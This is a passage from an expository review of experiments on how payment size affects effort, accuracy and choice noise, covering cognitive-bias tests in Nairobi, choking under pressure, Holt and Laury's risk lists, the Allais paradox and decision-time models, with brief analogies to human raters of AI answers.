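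That is close to the simple effort model of the auction experiments, in which a twentyfold rise in the cost of errors divides the standard deviation by 2.1. A fixed sensitivity parameter would divide it by 4.5. But one comparison is weak evidence for the effort model. As a third explanation, Camerer and Hogarth suspect that pay often narrows the spread by reducing extreme answers, which probably come from people who weren't thinking about the task.

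For example, suppose that 90 people in a group of 100 give answers with a standard deviation of 1, while the other ten answer carelessly, with a standard deviation of 5 around the same average. The group's variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, so its standard deviation is 1.8. If higher pay makes the careless ten as careful as everyone else, the group's standard deviation falls to 1, almost half what it was, although 90% of the group are as noisy as before. So a narrower spread in a group is weak evidence that its typical member has become more consistent. Camerer and Hogarth add that researchers who only want cleaner data could get much the same benefit from statistical methods that give outliers less weight.

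Pay can also widen the spread. William Samuelson and Max Bazerman had people bid for a company whose value only the owner knew. In the usual form of this problem, the company is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner, and it is worth 50% more to the bidder. The owner accepts any bid that is at least the company's value to the owner. The company is worth $75 to the bidder on average, but every positive bid loses money on average, so the best bid is zero. For example, the owner accepts $50 only when the company is worth $50 or less to the owner, which averages $25. The company is then worth an average of $37.50 to the bidder, who loses an average of $12.50 per deal.

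Few people find the solution. In one version, the median bid was 50 whether or not people played for real money, but real money increased the variance of the bids, perhaps because people who thought harder without finding the solution reached different wrong answers.

### Effort, know-how and what the task demands

Camerer and Hogarth explain these differences by adding task requirements and "cognitive capital" to Smith and Walker's effort model. Cognitive capital is the know-how a person brings, such as rules of thumb, formulas and experience with similar problems. Higher pay can increase effort within an experiment, but useful know-how takes days or years to build. Pay therefore helps most when effort is what people lack. It helps little when nearly everyone can already do the task or when hardly anyone knows how to approach it.

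In an experiment by Robert Libby and Marlys Lipe, performance pay led people to work longer, but the extra effort helped them much more with recalling items than with recognizing them. Participants studied 28 controls that an auditor might look for in a company, such as a rule that staff must mutilate spoiled checks. Some then had to recall as many as they could, and others had to pick them out of a longer list. One group received a flat $2, while the other earned 10 cents per correct item, with a $5 bonus for each of the top five performers. The people on performance pay worked about three minutes longer. They recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group, and recognized 16.3, compared with 15.8.

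Pupil width is a more direct measure of effort, because pupils dilate when people concentrate. Daniel Kahneman and Scott Peavler had people memorize nouns paired with digits, and paid 1 cent for some pairs and 5 cents for others. Pupils dilated slightly more for the 5-cent pairs, and people remembered 55% of them, compared with 18% of the 1-cent pairs. In another experiment, Kahneman and colleagues read out four digits and asked people to repeat them, sometimes adding 1 to each. Pupils again dilated more at higher pay, but accuracy, already 88% at the lower rate, did not improve.

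Extra effort can make people less accurate when they already have a good rule. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen asked participants to predict from 20 students' grades whether each had won honors. They gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and were right 66% of the time, while those who earned 10 cents per correct prediction tended to abandon it and were right 63% of the time. Camerer and Hogarth's summary table gives slightly different figures, with 70% for the unpaid group and 64% and 66% for two paid groups, but the unpaid group does best in both accounts. The formula also gives the same answer whenever the grades are the same, so someone who drops it in favor of their own judgment will probably become less consistent as well as less accurate.

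Robert Ashton's experiments with bond ratings separate effort from know-how more clearly. Participants predicted companies' ratings from three financial measures. Some groups also received a score that helped them predict the rating. Ashton offered some groups prizes of about $121 each, in 1997 money, for the two best performers.

| | Correct ratings, no prize | Correct ratings, prize | Variance, no prize | Variance, prize |
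|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 4.64 | 5.58 | 3.57 | 1.74 |
| With the score | 6.38 | 6.04 | 1.85 | 3.35 |

The same prize halved the variance for people without the score and nearly doubled it for people with it. The score alone also helped more than the prize alone. However, the prize may have led people to depart from the score for a reason other than overthinking. If everyone has the same score and only the top two win, someone who follows it faithfully is unlikely to win, so it makes sense to gamble on being different. Arkes and colleagues' 10-cent payments didn't create this incentive to gamble, and performance fell there too.

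Pay can also make people worse at puzzles that need a sudden insight. Sam Glucksberg asked people to fix a candle to a wall, which required realizing that the box holding the tacks could serve as a shelf. He offered money to the fastest solvers. The offer cut the average time from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes when a visual clue made the solution easy to see, but raised it from 7.4 to 11.1 minutes when there was no clue. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that the people competing for money worked harder on the obvious approaches, which kept them from seeing the unusual one.

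Pay sometimes reduces noise that people produce on purpose. In probability-matching experiments, participants predict over many rounds which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on at random 60% of the time, the best strategy is to predict red every time. Many people predict red on only some rounds, and one explanation is that repeating the same answer hundreds of times is boring. In a version by Sidney Siegel and colleagues, participants predicted the more likely light 70% of the time without pay, 77% with a reward and 93% with a stronger incentive. They became more consistent and more accurate, although the best strategy takes almost no thought and only requires giving up variety.

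### Some pay and more pay

Camerer and Hogarth found that, among studies in which pay changed average behavior, a disproportionate number of the changes came from introducing performance pay where there had been none. Raising existing performance pay was more likely to have no effect, even when experimenters multiplied it by 2, 4 or 20. In one clerical experiment, people copied data from questionnaires onto forms. Those who earned a bonus for every questionnaire above a set hourly rate copied more, with fewer errors, than those without a bonus. The size of the bonus made no difference, although the largest of the five tested was five times the smallest.

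This strengthens the doubt about Smith and Walker's auction results, since their lowest payoff multiplier was zero. Camerer and Hogarth also report Smith and Walker's estimate that one earlier session of experience narrowed the spread of bids about as much as a twentyfold rise in payoffs.

Paying participants instead of not paying them probably had less effect in these experiments than it would elsewhere, because most participants were volunteers. Volunteers tend to be curious and willing to think without a bonus. Camerer and Hogarth warn against extending the results to less motivated people, such as students who must take part for course credit or shoppers stopped for an interview in a mall.

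Pay can affect the quantity and quality of work differently. Camerer and Hogarth describe an analysis in which Douglas Jenkins and colleagues pooled 47 studies, mostly of clerical tasks. Higher pay generally increased the amount of work people did. Only six of the studies measured quality, and in those pay had a weak effect on it.

Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which a theory of rational choice failed at low stakes and succeeded at high ones. Economists often respond to evidence of irrational behavior by saying that people would choose rationally if enough money were at stake. But most of the experiments Camerer and Hogarth reviewed paid modest sums, so the economists' claim remained largely untested for the amounts that people face in major decisions.

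### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested very large rewards with 1,236 students in Nairobi, most of them from the city's largest public university. They chose Nairobi because they could afford to pay bonuses there that were huge for the participants. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee, and only then learned of a possible bonus for two questions of a different kind. The researchers picked one of these two questions at random and paid the bonus if the answer was right. Depending on the session, the bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), which is standard for a laboratory, or 13,000 shillings, which was 108% of the median student's monthly income.

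The questions came from four tasks that reliably produce systematic errors, or cognitive biases. Each has a correct answer.

The first task tests whether people take account of how common something is. In one problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Participants estimated the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer. Of every 1,000 women, about 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 without it, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%. Most people give a much higher figure. The researchers also used an easier version, which stated the problem in numbers of women and added a diagram.

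In the second task, participants had to test the rule that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. They saw four cards, showing 3, 8, green and brown. The correct choice is to turn over the 8 and the brown card, because only a card with an even number and a brown side breaks the rule. Many people turn over the green card, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. In a familiar version, participants had to enforce a minimum drinking age of 18 in a bar. The cards showed a beer, a soda, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old, and they needed to check the beer and the 16-year-old.

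The third task used two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings. The tempting answer is 10, but then the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120.

The last task measured anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Each student generated a number near 20 or near 80 from the last digit of their phone number and their year of birth. They said whether some quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below this number. Then they estimated the quantity.

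| Task | Seconds per question, small bonus | Seconds, large bonus | Correct, no bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-type problem, percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Cancer-type problem, counts and diagram | 369 | 560 | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, numbers and colors | 175 | 227 | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, drinking age | 106 | 135 | 53% | 59% | 62% |
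| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 213 | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Anchoring (pull of the number) | 98 | 121 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The large bonus raised response times by 39% overall, so students took it seriously. The small bonus had almost no effect on response times. The large bonus produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy over the small one only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. For anchoring, the table shows how much the estimate rose with each extra point in the irrelevant number. An effect of 0.5 means that someone who started from 80 guessed about 30 higher than someone who started from 20. The large bonus, worth a month's income, did not weaken this effect.

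Enke and colleagues can rule out that the larger bonus produced a gain of more than 4 percentage points on the percentage version of the cancer-type problem or more than 3 points on the abstract cards. For the easier versions, gains of up to 18 and 14 points remain possible. The comparison with no bonus is also less secure, because the unpaid questions always came first and students may have improved with practice or grown tired.

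Harrison's point that laboratory mistakes cost too little to matter can't explain these errors. Enke and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is usually conceptual. On the bat-and-ball question, a student who distrusts the tempting answer can check it by adding two numbers. A student who doesn't see how to combine the figures in the cancer question has no such quick check. Within each pay level, students who spent an extra minute on a problem were only about one percentage point more likely to solve it. Students may have spent longer on problems they found hard, so this correlation could understate how much an extra minute of thought helps.

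Students' confidence barely rose with the bonus, either. It already averaged 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 for both the card problems and the Cognitive Reflection Test. People who are sure of a wrong answer have little reason to reconsider it. A group of 68 forecasters, mainly experimental economists, also overestimated the bonuses' effect. They predicted that accuracy would improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

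### How an error can be consistent

An error that persists despite a large reward may be quite different from choice noise. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, about half of all answers were the same tempting wrong number for each question, 39% were right, and only about one in ten were anything else. Careless mistakes should have been scattered over many numbers, so the students who were wrong had mostly followed the same line of thought. They would probably make the same mistake if asked again, but Enke and colleagues can't confirm this because they did not ask any question twice.

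The logit formula allows for such errors if it uses the utility gap as the person sees it. Suppose someone mistakenly thinks that a wrong answer is more likely to earn the bonus, and picks it 60% of the time. If the bonus grows tenfold and λ stays the same, that share rises to 98%, as it did for the better lottery in the earlier example, so the person becomes much more consistent but much less accurate. The Nairobi students' accuracy did not collapse like this. Most of them probably began near their limit, with little doubt for a larger bonus to remove.

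The students who could win a month's income spent much longer on each question than those who could win $1.30, so they evidently cared more about being right. On most tasks, though, someone who saw only the answers could not have told the two groups apart.

### Choking under pressure

Very large rewards can also make performance worse, which psychologists call choking under pressure. The idea goes back to a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, in which mice learned to tell a safe area from one that gave electric shocks. They learned fastest when the shocks were of medium strength, which suggested that too much arousal can hurt learning, as too little does. Psychologists have since proposed several explanations for choking. People who badly want to succeed may think consciously about a skill that works better by habit, like a golfer analyzing a swing. Pressure can also narrow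 their attention, which hurts when a problem needs an unusual idea, or the prize itself can distract them.

*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2005) tested large cash rewards in a rural town in India. The researchers randomly assigned 87 residents to one of three pay levels, and each resident played six games. One was a packing puzzle, two tested memory and concentration, and three tested motor skills, such as steering a ball through a maze or throwing tennis balls at a target. A "very good" score in a game earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the player's pay level. A "good" score earned half as much, and anything lower earned nothing. The average person in rural India spent 495 rupees a month, so one game at the top rate could pay about 80% of that.

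| Top payment per game | Games with a "very good" score | Share of possible earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rupees | 25.6% | 35.4% |
| 40 rupees | 22.2% | 36.7% |
| 400 rupees | 6.3% | 19.5% |

The first two groups did about equally well, and the group with the most to win did far worse than either (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Ariely and colleagues had expected pressure to hurt creativity and motor skills more than concentration, but they found no clear difference between the types of game. When each game was analyzed separately, the drop in earnings was significant in three of the six, but not in the ball-throwing or digit-recall games.

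They also ran experiments in the United States, at MIT and the University of Chicago. One compared a task that required thought with one that didn't, and high pay affected performance on the two differently, as they had predicted. Another replaced money with social pressure. They summarize all the experiments by writing that high rewards can harm performance "with some important exceptions", and the abstract of the published version, *Large stakes and big mistakes* (2009), keeps this qualification.

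The Indian results should be treated with caution because the groups had only about 29 people each, and the participants averaged 5.6 years of schooling and were playing unfamiliar games. People whose jobs carry large bonuses have usually chosen the work and practiced it, which may protect them from choking. The effect may also fade quickly. One of the games, in which players drop a ball into a slot by moving two rods, comes from an earlier study by Roy Baumeister. According to Camerer and Hogarth, his paid players did worse than unpaid ones on the first trial, with 28.3 points against 33.6, but about equally well on the second. That study was also flawed, because the paid players had a stated goal to reach as well.

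The Indian experiment shows that large rewards can lower accuracy, but not whether they make people less consistent. A player may miss a target because throws become more scattered or because they all land too far to the left, and a count of hits doesn't distinguish these causes.

The Nairobi university students were offered rewards of a similar size relative to their income, but showed no comparable collapse in performance. They answered written questions and none ran out of time, and many of the questions were so hard that scores had little room to fall. The Indian games tested memory and dexterity while an experimenter watched, often with a limited number of attempts. These differences may explain the contrast, but no experiment has varied them one at a time with the same people.

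### Gneezy's reassessment

Uri Gneezy, who worked on both the Nairobi and the Indian studies, accepts in *Experimental methods* (2026) that money sometimes increases effort and reduces noise, but argues that economists have turned performance pay from a useful practice into a rigid rule. Camerer and Hogarth had already found that the *American Economic Review* published no experiments without performance pay from 1970 to 1997. According to Gneezy, the journal *Experimental Economics* still considers only experiments that use incentives.

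The rule is strict, but the evidence for it is limited. Gneezy cites a review by Ralph Hertwig and Andreas Ortmann of 186 studies published in a journal of decision research. Only ten systematically compared paid with unpaid participants, and five of those found no significant main effect of payment. A review by Sarah Bonner and colleagues found that pay improved performance in about half of the experiments they examined.

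Going from no pay to some pay, the step found to matter most, can also make performance worse. In an experiment by Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, people who earned a small amount for solving questions from an IQ test did worse than people who earned nothing, though larger payments worked better than small ones. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that the money displaces people's other reasons for trying. A tiny payment may also suggest that the task isn't important. Comparing small payments with large ones would therefore lead an experimenter to conclude that money improves performance, while comparing small payments with none would lead to the opposite conclusion.

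Payment does reduce some biases. Gneezy's main example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Gary Charness and colleagues found that modest payments made this error substantially less common than in the original unpaid studies. But Gneezy also cites a recent experiment with the Allais paradox, a classic lottery puzzle, in which departures from standard theory grew with the stakes.

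Complicated payment rules can add noise. To learn how likely people think an event is, researchers often pay them by a formula designed to make honest reports the most rewarding choice. David Danz and colleagues tested one popular formula of this kind in a setting where participants knew the true probability. When the researchers explained the payments in detail, more than 40% of the reports were wrong and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when they received no numerical information about the incentives.

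Gneezy recommends that economists keep paying for the behavior a study is mainly about, but accept unpaid questions for secondary measures such as beliefs or attitudes to risk. Camerer and Hogarth had earlier proposed that a referee who objects to unpaid data should have to show that pay matters in similar tasks, and that researchers should run the experiment both with and without pay where past results conflict.

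Gneezy also suggests that clearer instructions or more time may improve decisions as much as higher rewards do, for less money. The Nairobi results give little support for allowing more time, since students who took much longer were seldom more accurate. They give more support for changing how a problem is presented. At the small bonus, 19% of students solved the card problem with numbers and colors, and 59% solved the same problem when it was about checking ages in a bar. Raising the bonus a hundredfold produced nothing close to that 40-point gain on any task.

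## Lottery choices with prizes raised up to ninety times

The questions in Nairobi had correct answers, so the researchers could check whether a month's income made students more accurate. Choices between gambles have no such answers, because the best choice depends on the person's taste for risk. This makes them more like a rater's preference between two AI answers, but the results are harder to interpret. If people choose differently when the prizes grow, their choices may have become less noisy, or their taste for risk may have changed.

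### A list of ten choices

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people a list of ten choices between a safer gamble, A, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, B, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In each row, both gambles had the same chance of paying the higher prize, and that chance rose by 10 percentage points from one row to the next. The table shows five of the ten rows.

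| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payout of A | Average payout of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cares only about the average payout takes A in the first four rows and B in the other six. A more cautious person switches to B later. By row 10 everyone should have switched, because B then pays $3.85 for certain.

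Nobody with stable preferences should switch back. If p is the chance of the higher prize, the advantage of B over A in expected utility is

p[u(3.85) − u(2.00)] − (1 − p)[u(1.60) − u(0.10)]

The first bracket is what B gains when the higher prize comes up, and the second is what it loses when the lower one does. Both are positive for anyone who likes money. As p rises, the gain gets more weight and the loss gets less, so B's advantage grows with every row and crosses zero only once. A person who takes B in row 5 and A in row 7 is therefore inconsistent, whatever their attitude to risk.

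The experiment had 212 participants, mostly students but also some business school faculty. Everyone began with the list above, and the experimenters played out one row drawn at random for real money. Most people then saw the same list with prizes 20, 50 or 90 times as large, first hypothetically and then for real, though some people in the 20-times sessions saw only one of these two versions. Everyone finished with the original low-pay list. To play for the large real prizes, people had to give up their winnings from the first list, and nobody declined. At 90 times the original prizes, A paid $180 or $144 and B paid $346.50 or $9. The table gives the average number of safe choices out of ten.

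| Size of the large prizes | People | First low-pay list | Large prizes, hypothetical | Large prizes, real | Last low-pay list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 175 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

People were somewhat cautious at low pay and became much more cautious as the real prizes grew. Of the 150 people who played for 20 times the original prizes, 84 made more safe choices than at low pay and only 20 made fewer. At 90 times, six of the 18 people took the safe gamble even when the risky one offered a 90% chance of $346.50. The added caution disappeared when the last list returned to the original prizes, so it came from the size of the prizes and not from practice or earlier winnings. Large hypothetical prizes had almost no effect.

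### Few people switched back, whatever the prizes

In the first low-pay list, 28 of the 212 people (13%) switched back from B to A at least once. In the last low-pay list, 14 (6.6%) did. The rate was about 5.5% for real prizes at 50 and 90 times the original size, and between 8% and 10% for the hypothetical lists.

These figures are weak evidence that large real prizes make people a little more consistent. Only 37 people played for the two largest sets of prizes, so 5.5% is about two people. The order of the lists also explains the pattern about as well as the prizes do. The share of people who chose inconsistently was 13% on the first list they saw, 8% to 10% on the second, 5.5% on the third and 6.6% on the fourth. It halved between the first and last lists, which had identical prizes.

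Counting how often people switch back also misses some choice noise. A person whose switching point moves from row 5 to row 6 between the first list and the last has changed an answer without switching back. Among people who played for large real prizes, slightly fewer than half made the same number of safe choices on the two low-pay lists, about as many moved by one row, and very few moved further. So more than half changed at least one answer, although roughly 95% of their row-by-row answers matched. That is far higher than the 76% to 81% agreement in Spicer and colleagues' experiments, partly because most rows in this list are easy for any given person. The noise was concentrated near the switching point, where the two gambles were about equally attractive. Holt and Laury noticed that people often filled in the top and bottom of the list first, and that the answers they crossed out and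 changed tended to be near that point.

### Separating noise from taste

Holt and Laury had reason to measure noise because less noisy choices can look like greater caution. Someone who flips a coin for every row makes five safe choices on average, so a person who prefers seven safe choices but chooses carelessly will average between five and seven. If large prizes make that person more careful, their average will move toward seven even though their taste for risk has not changed.

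To allow for this, Holt and Laury used a choice rule proposed by Duncan Luce:

P(A) = U_A^(1/μ) / (U_A^(1/μ) + U_B^(1/μ))

Here U_A and U_B are the expected utilities of the two gambles, and μ is the amount of noise. The log odds of choosing A are ln(U_A/U_B)/μ. This is the logit formula again, with 1/μ as the sensitivity parameter and log utilities in place of utilities.

The estimate of μ was 0.134, so the sensitivity parameter was about 7.5. A gamble with 10% more expected utility than its rival would be chosen 67% of the time, and one with 20% more would be chosen 80% of the time. Holt and Laury fitted this single value to all four levels of real pay, along with a utility function that allows caution to grow with the prizes. The fit was close at nearly every level, and worst for prizes 50 times the original size, where only 19 people took part.

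The change in risk aversion was large by comparison. Economists measure how cautious people are with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who cares only about the average payoff and 0.5 for someone whose utility is the square root of money. By Holt and Laury's estimates, the index rises from 0.30 for a $2 prize to 1.2 for a $180 prize.

The share of people making six or more safe choices rose from 40% at low pay to 62% when the real prizes were 20 times as large, and a fall in noise alone is unlikely to explain this. In the logit formula, less noise moves the share choosing an option further from 50% but never across it. If people had much the same preferences, less noise should have pushed the 40% lower. A very mixed group could in principle behave differently, but most people were already consistent within the first list, so the larger prizes had little visible noise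 to remove.

This is weaker evidence that noise stays constant as prizes rise. Holt and Laury did not estimate μ separately for each level of pay, so μ could have changed modestly without showing in the fit. Luce's rule also compares utilities as a ratio, so a constant μ means that noise grows in proportion to the utilities, as it would if people judged values by their relative size.

Much of what μ measures may be differences between people rather than noise in their choices. When Holt and Laury dropped everyone who had ever switched back, μ fell only from 0.134 to 0.110. The remaining people were consistent within each list but switched at different rows, and a model that gives everyone the same taste has to treat those differences as noise. A reward model that pools many raters into one set of scores also treats their disagreements as noise.

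### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in 1953. In the first, option A pays a large sum X for certain, while option B pays 5X with a 10% chance, X with an 89% chance and nothing with a 1% chance. In the second, A pays X with an 11% chance and B pays 5X with a 10% chance, and otherwise they pay nothing. Many people take A in the first choice and B in the second, a pattern that is still a problem for the standard theory of risk.

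Expected utility theory, in which a person weighs the utility of each prize by its probability, rules this combination out. Imagine drawing one of 100 balls. In the first choice, 89 of the balls pay X whichever option you take, and in the second the same 89 pay nothing whichever you take. These balls cannot give anyone a reason to prefer one option. The other 11 are the same in both choices: A pays X on all of them, while B pays 5X on ten and nothing on one. The gap in expected utility between A and B is therefore identical in the two choices:

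0.11u(X) − 0.10u(5X) − 0.01u(0)

A person should take A both times or B both times. Economists call the underlying principle the independence axiom.

Allais set X at 100 million old francs, or about $3.25 million today, because he thought certainty matters most when the sums are large relative to a person's wealth. Later experiments with real money used small prizes, so defenders of the theory could still give the familiar reply that people would follow it if enough money were at stake.

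In *How Real is Hypothetical?* (2024), Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues tested this with 955 students in Nairobi. In the low-stakes version X was 100 Kenyan shillings, about $0.80. In the high-stakes version every prize was 100 times larger, so X was 10,000 shillings, the median participant's monthly income. Each person in the real-money groups made only one of the two choices, because paying one of two choices at random would have meant that option A in the first choice was no longer certain. The researchers therefore could not see which individuals broke the axiom, so they compared the share of people choosing A in the two choices. Under expected utility the shares should be equal.

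| Prizes | Chose A, first choice | Chose A, second choice | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| High, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Low, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| High, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

With real money, the departure from expected utility more than doubled as the prizes rose a hundredfold (p = 0.024).

Ordinary choice noise cannot explain a difference of either size. If the utility gap and λ are the same in both choices, the logit formula gives the same share for both, whatever the prizes. Noise could create a difference only if people were more careless about one choice than the other, and even then it would pull both shares toward 50% without moving either past it. This could just about account for the low-stakes result, where both shares are well under 50% and perhaps very few people really wanted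 A. It can't account for the high-stakes result, where one share is above 50% and the other below, unless the 56% is above 50% only by chance. In that case, the students must have chosen more or less at random when offered a month's income for certain.

Gneezy and colleagues conclude that noise probably made the effect of the stakes look smaller than it was. If some students facing high stakes still chose by mistake, the true share preferring A was above 56.0% in the first choice and below 31.8% in the second.

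People in the hypothetical groups made both choices, so the data show each person's pattern. With high hypothetical prizes, 38.4% took A and then B, the combination Allais predicted, and 7.5% took B and then A. Random slips should produce the two combinations about equally often, so they might explain around 15 percentage points of the 46% who broke the axiom. The rest needs a systematic explanation.

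### Why larger prizes produce more departures

Theories that depart from expected utility can explain why the paradox grows with the prizes. In rank-dependent utility, one of the best known, people treat a probability p as if it were a weight π(p). They typically give small chances too much weight, and give near-certainty too little. With the utility of nothing set at zero, Gneezy and colleagues show that a person makes Allais's combination of choices when

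1 + [1 − π(0.99)] / π(0.10) > u(5X) / u(X) > π(0.11) / π(0.10)

So the middle term, the value of the larger prize relative to the smaller one, has to fall between the two outer terms. For someone who uses the true probabilities, both outer terms equal 1.1, so no value fits. With illustrative weights of 0.19 for a 10% chance, 0.20 for 11% and 0.91 for 99%, any value between 1.05 and 1.47 fits.

When prizes are small, most people fall outside the window. To someone choosing between 100 and 500 shillings, the larger prize is probably worth several times the smaller one, so they choose B both times. As the prizes grow, this ratio falls. Holt and Laury's utility function, fitted to Americans, gives a ratio of 3.2 when X is $0.80 and 1.8 when X is $80. The average person would still be just above the window, but more cautious people would be in it. On this account, higher stakes bring out the paradox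 by changing how much people value the prizes relative to one another, the same change in taste that Holt and Laury saw.

Departures from expected utility also had less room to appear at low stakes. More than 85% of people took B in the first choice and almost 95% did in the second, so the shares who didn't take B were too small to differ by much. The growth from 9.8 to 24.1 points therefore doesn't mean that the students reasoned worse about large sums. An economist who read departures from expected utility as carelessness would get the direction of the effect wrong. A sensitivity parameter fitted on the assumption of expected utility could fall as the prizes rose, even if every student chose more carefully.

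The two experiments gave different results for hypothetical prizes. In Holt and Laury's lists, large hypothetical prizes did not change choices from those made at low pay. When people in Nairobi imagined high prizes, the share choosing A was much closer to the real high-stakes figure than when they played for low prizes, though they still underestimated their own caution. Holt and Laury's participants had just completed the same list for small sums and may have repeated their answers, which could explain the difference.

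### Whether people think longer when more is at stake

Higher stakes could reduce noise by making people put in more effort, and decision time is the easiest sign of effort to record. In the Nairobi experiment, the median student spent 118 seconds on the choice when the real prizes were low and 137 seconds when they were high. The difference is significant but small for a hundredfold increase in the prizes, and students departed from expected utility more often when the prizes were high.

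An earlier experiment, reported in *Lottery Choice* (Wilcox, 1993), used decision time to measure the effort of deciding. Decision time responded to incentives as a simple decision-cost model predicts. Choices changed only when the gambles were complex, and statistical tests indicated that the change was more than a difference in the amount of error. When a choice is simple, people can apparently decide well enough without the extra effort that better pay would prompt.

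In *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) varied how much money people lost by taking time to decide. They had 112 students at the University of Konstanz choose between lotteries in 180 pairs, with a limit of 15 seconds per choice. For each choice the students started with €3 in a "time account", which shrank by 0, 10, 30 or 100 cents for every second they took, depending on their group.

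| Cost per second | Average decision time | Error parameter τ | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.05 seconds | 0.153 | 71% |
| 10 cents | 1.77 seconds | 0.243 | 67% |
| 30 cents | 1.70 seconds | 0.218 | 67% |
| 100 cents | 1.30 seconds | 0.283 | 62% |

The error parameter τ works like the inverse of λ, so a higher τ means more noise. For a pair of lotteries with an average gap in utility, the estimates imply that a student picks the worse one 24% of the time when thinking is free and 35% of the time when it costs 100 cents a second. For the check in the last column, the researchers fitted each student's preferences to 120 of the pairs and predicted their choices in the other 60. The students who paid the most for their time were the hardest to predict.

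Risk aversion showed no consistent change between the groups, so the cost of time affected the noise in people's choices but did not affect their taste for risk. *Tempus Fugit* similarly reports that time pressure had no effect on attitudes to risk when people could only gain, though it made them more risk averse when they could lose. In Holt and Laury's experiment, by contrast, larger prizes had a strong effect on taste for risk and no clear effect on consistency.

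In the Konstanz experiment, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij did not measure noise by asking the same question twice. They counted a choice as an error if it didn't fit the preferences they had estimated for the student, so the result depends on their theory of those preferences, although a more flexible utility function gave similar results. They also ran only four sessions, one for each cost of time, so anything unusual about a single session would look like an effect of the cost.

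### Slow choices are often close ones

In the raw data from Konstanz, each extra second went with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the chance of choosing the better lottery. But hard choices take longer and also produce more errors, so this correlation is weak evidence on whether thinking helps. The cost of time varied between groups for reasons unrelated to how hard the lotteries were, so Hausfeld and Resnjanskij used only the differences in time that the cost had created. By this estimate, each extra second raised the chance of a better choice by 2.3 to 3.7 points. The estimate assumes that the cost affected choices only by speeding them up. If watching the money drain away also distracted the students, the true benefit of an extra second is smaller.

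Other experiments confirm that people take longest when the options are close. Moffatt (2005), in *Stochastic Choice and the Allocation of Cognitive Effort*, used each person's lottery choices to estimate their attitude to risk, and from that how close they were to indifference on each problem. People spent significantly more time on problems where they were nearly indifferent. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The allocation of time in decision-making*, found the same tendency in 27 choices between sums of money paid at different dates. Their model of how people divide their time explained 54% of the variance in average decision time.

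Long deliberation over a close choice may be sensible, even though a mistake between two nearly equal options loses almost nothing. In Hausfeld and Resnjanskij's model, the benefit of one more second is the utility gap multiplied by how much that second improves the chance of choosing correctly. A small gap reduces this benefit directly, but it can also make the second factor large, because an easy choice is settled almost at once and more thought adds nothing to it. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

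Oud, Krajbich and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, disagree that people divide their time optimally. Their participants spent too long on choices where little depended on the answer and didn't adjust when incentives favored spending the time elsewhere. Cutting people off when they took too long improved how they used their time. A cut-off could only have hurt participants who were already dividing their time optimally.

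A model from psychology, the drift-diffusion model, shows how time, noise and the utility gap fit together. It represents a decision as a running tally of evidence that moves toward the better option at an average speed μ (a different quantity from Holt and Laury's μ), with random steps along the way. The person chooses when the tally reaches one of two limits, which are a distance B apart. If the tally starts halfway between them and the random steps have a standard size, the chance of choosing the better option is

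P = 1 / (1 + exp(−μB))

Because the speed μ is proportional to the utility gap, this is again the logit formula, with a sensitivity parameter λ proportional to B. A person who waits for more evidence before choosing has a higher λ. Close choices are slow because the tally takes longer to reach a limit when the utility gap is small.

Hausfeld and Resnjanskij estimated B = 2.73 and μ = 0.35 for the students who paid nothing for time, which gives a 72% chance of the better choice. For those who paid 100 cents a second, the estimates were B = 1.34 and μ = 0.40, which gives 63%. Evidence arrived about as fast in both groups, but the students who paid for time chose after gathering about half as much of it. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij also report that the students made fewer errors when the lotteries had higher payoffs, as one would expect if people wait for more evidence when more depends on the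 choice.

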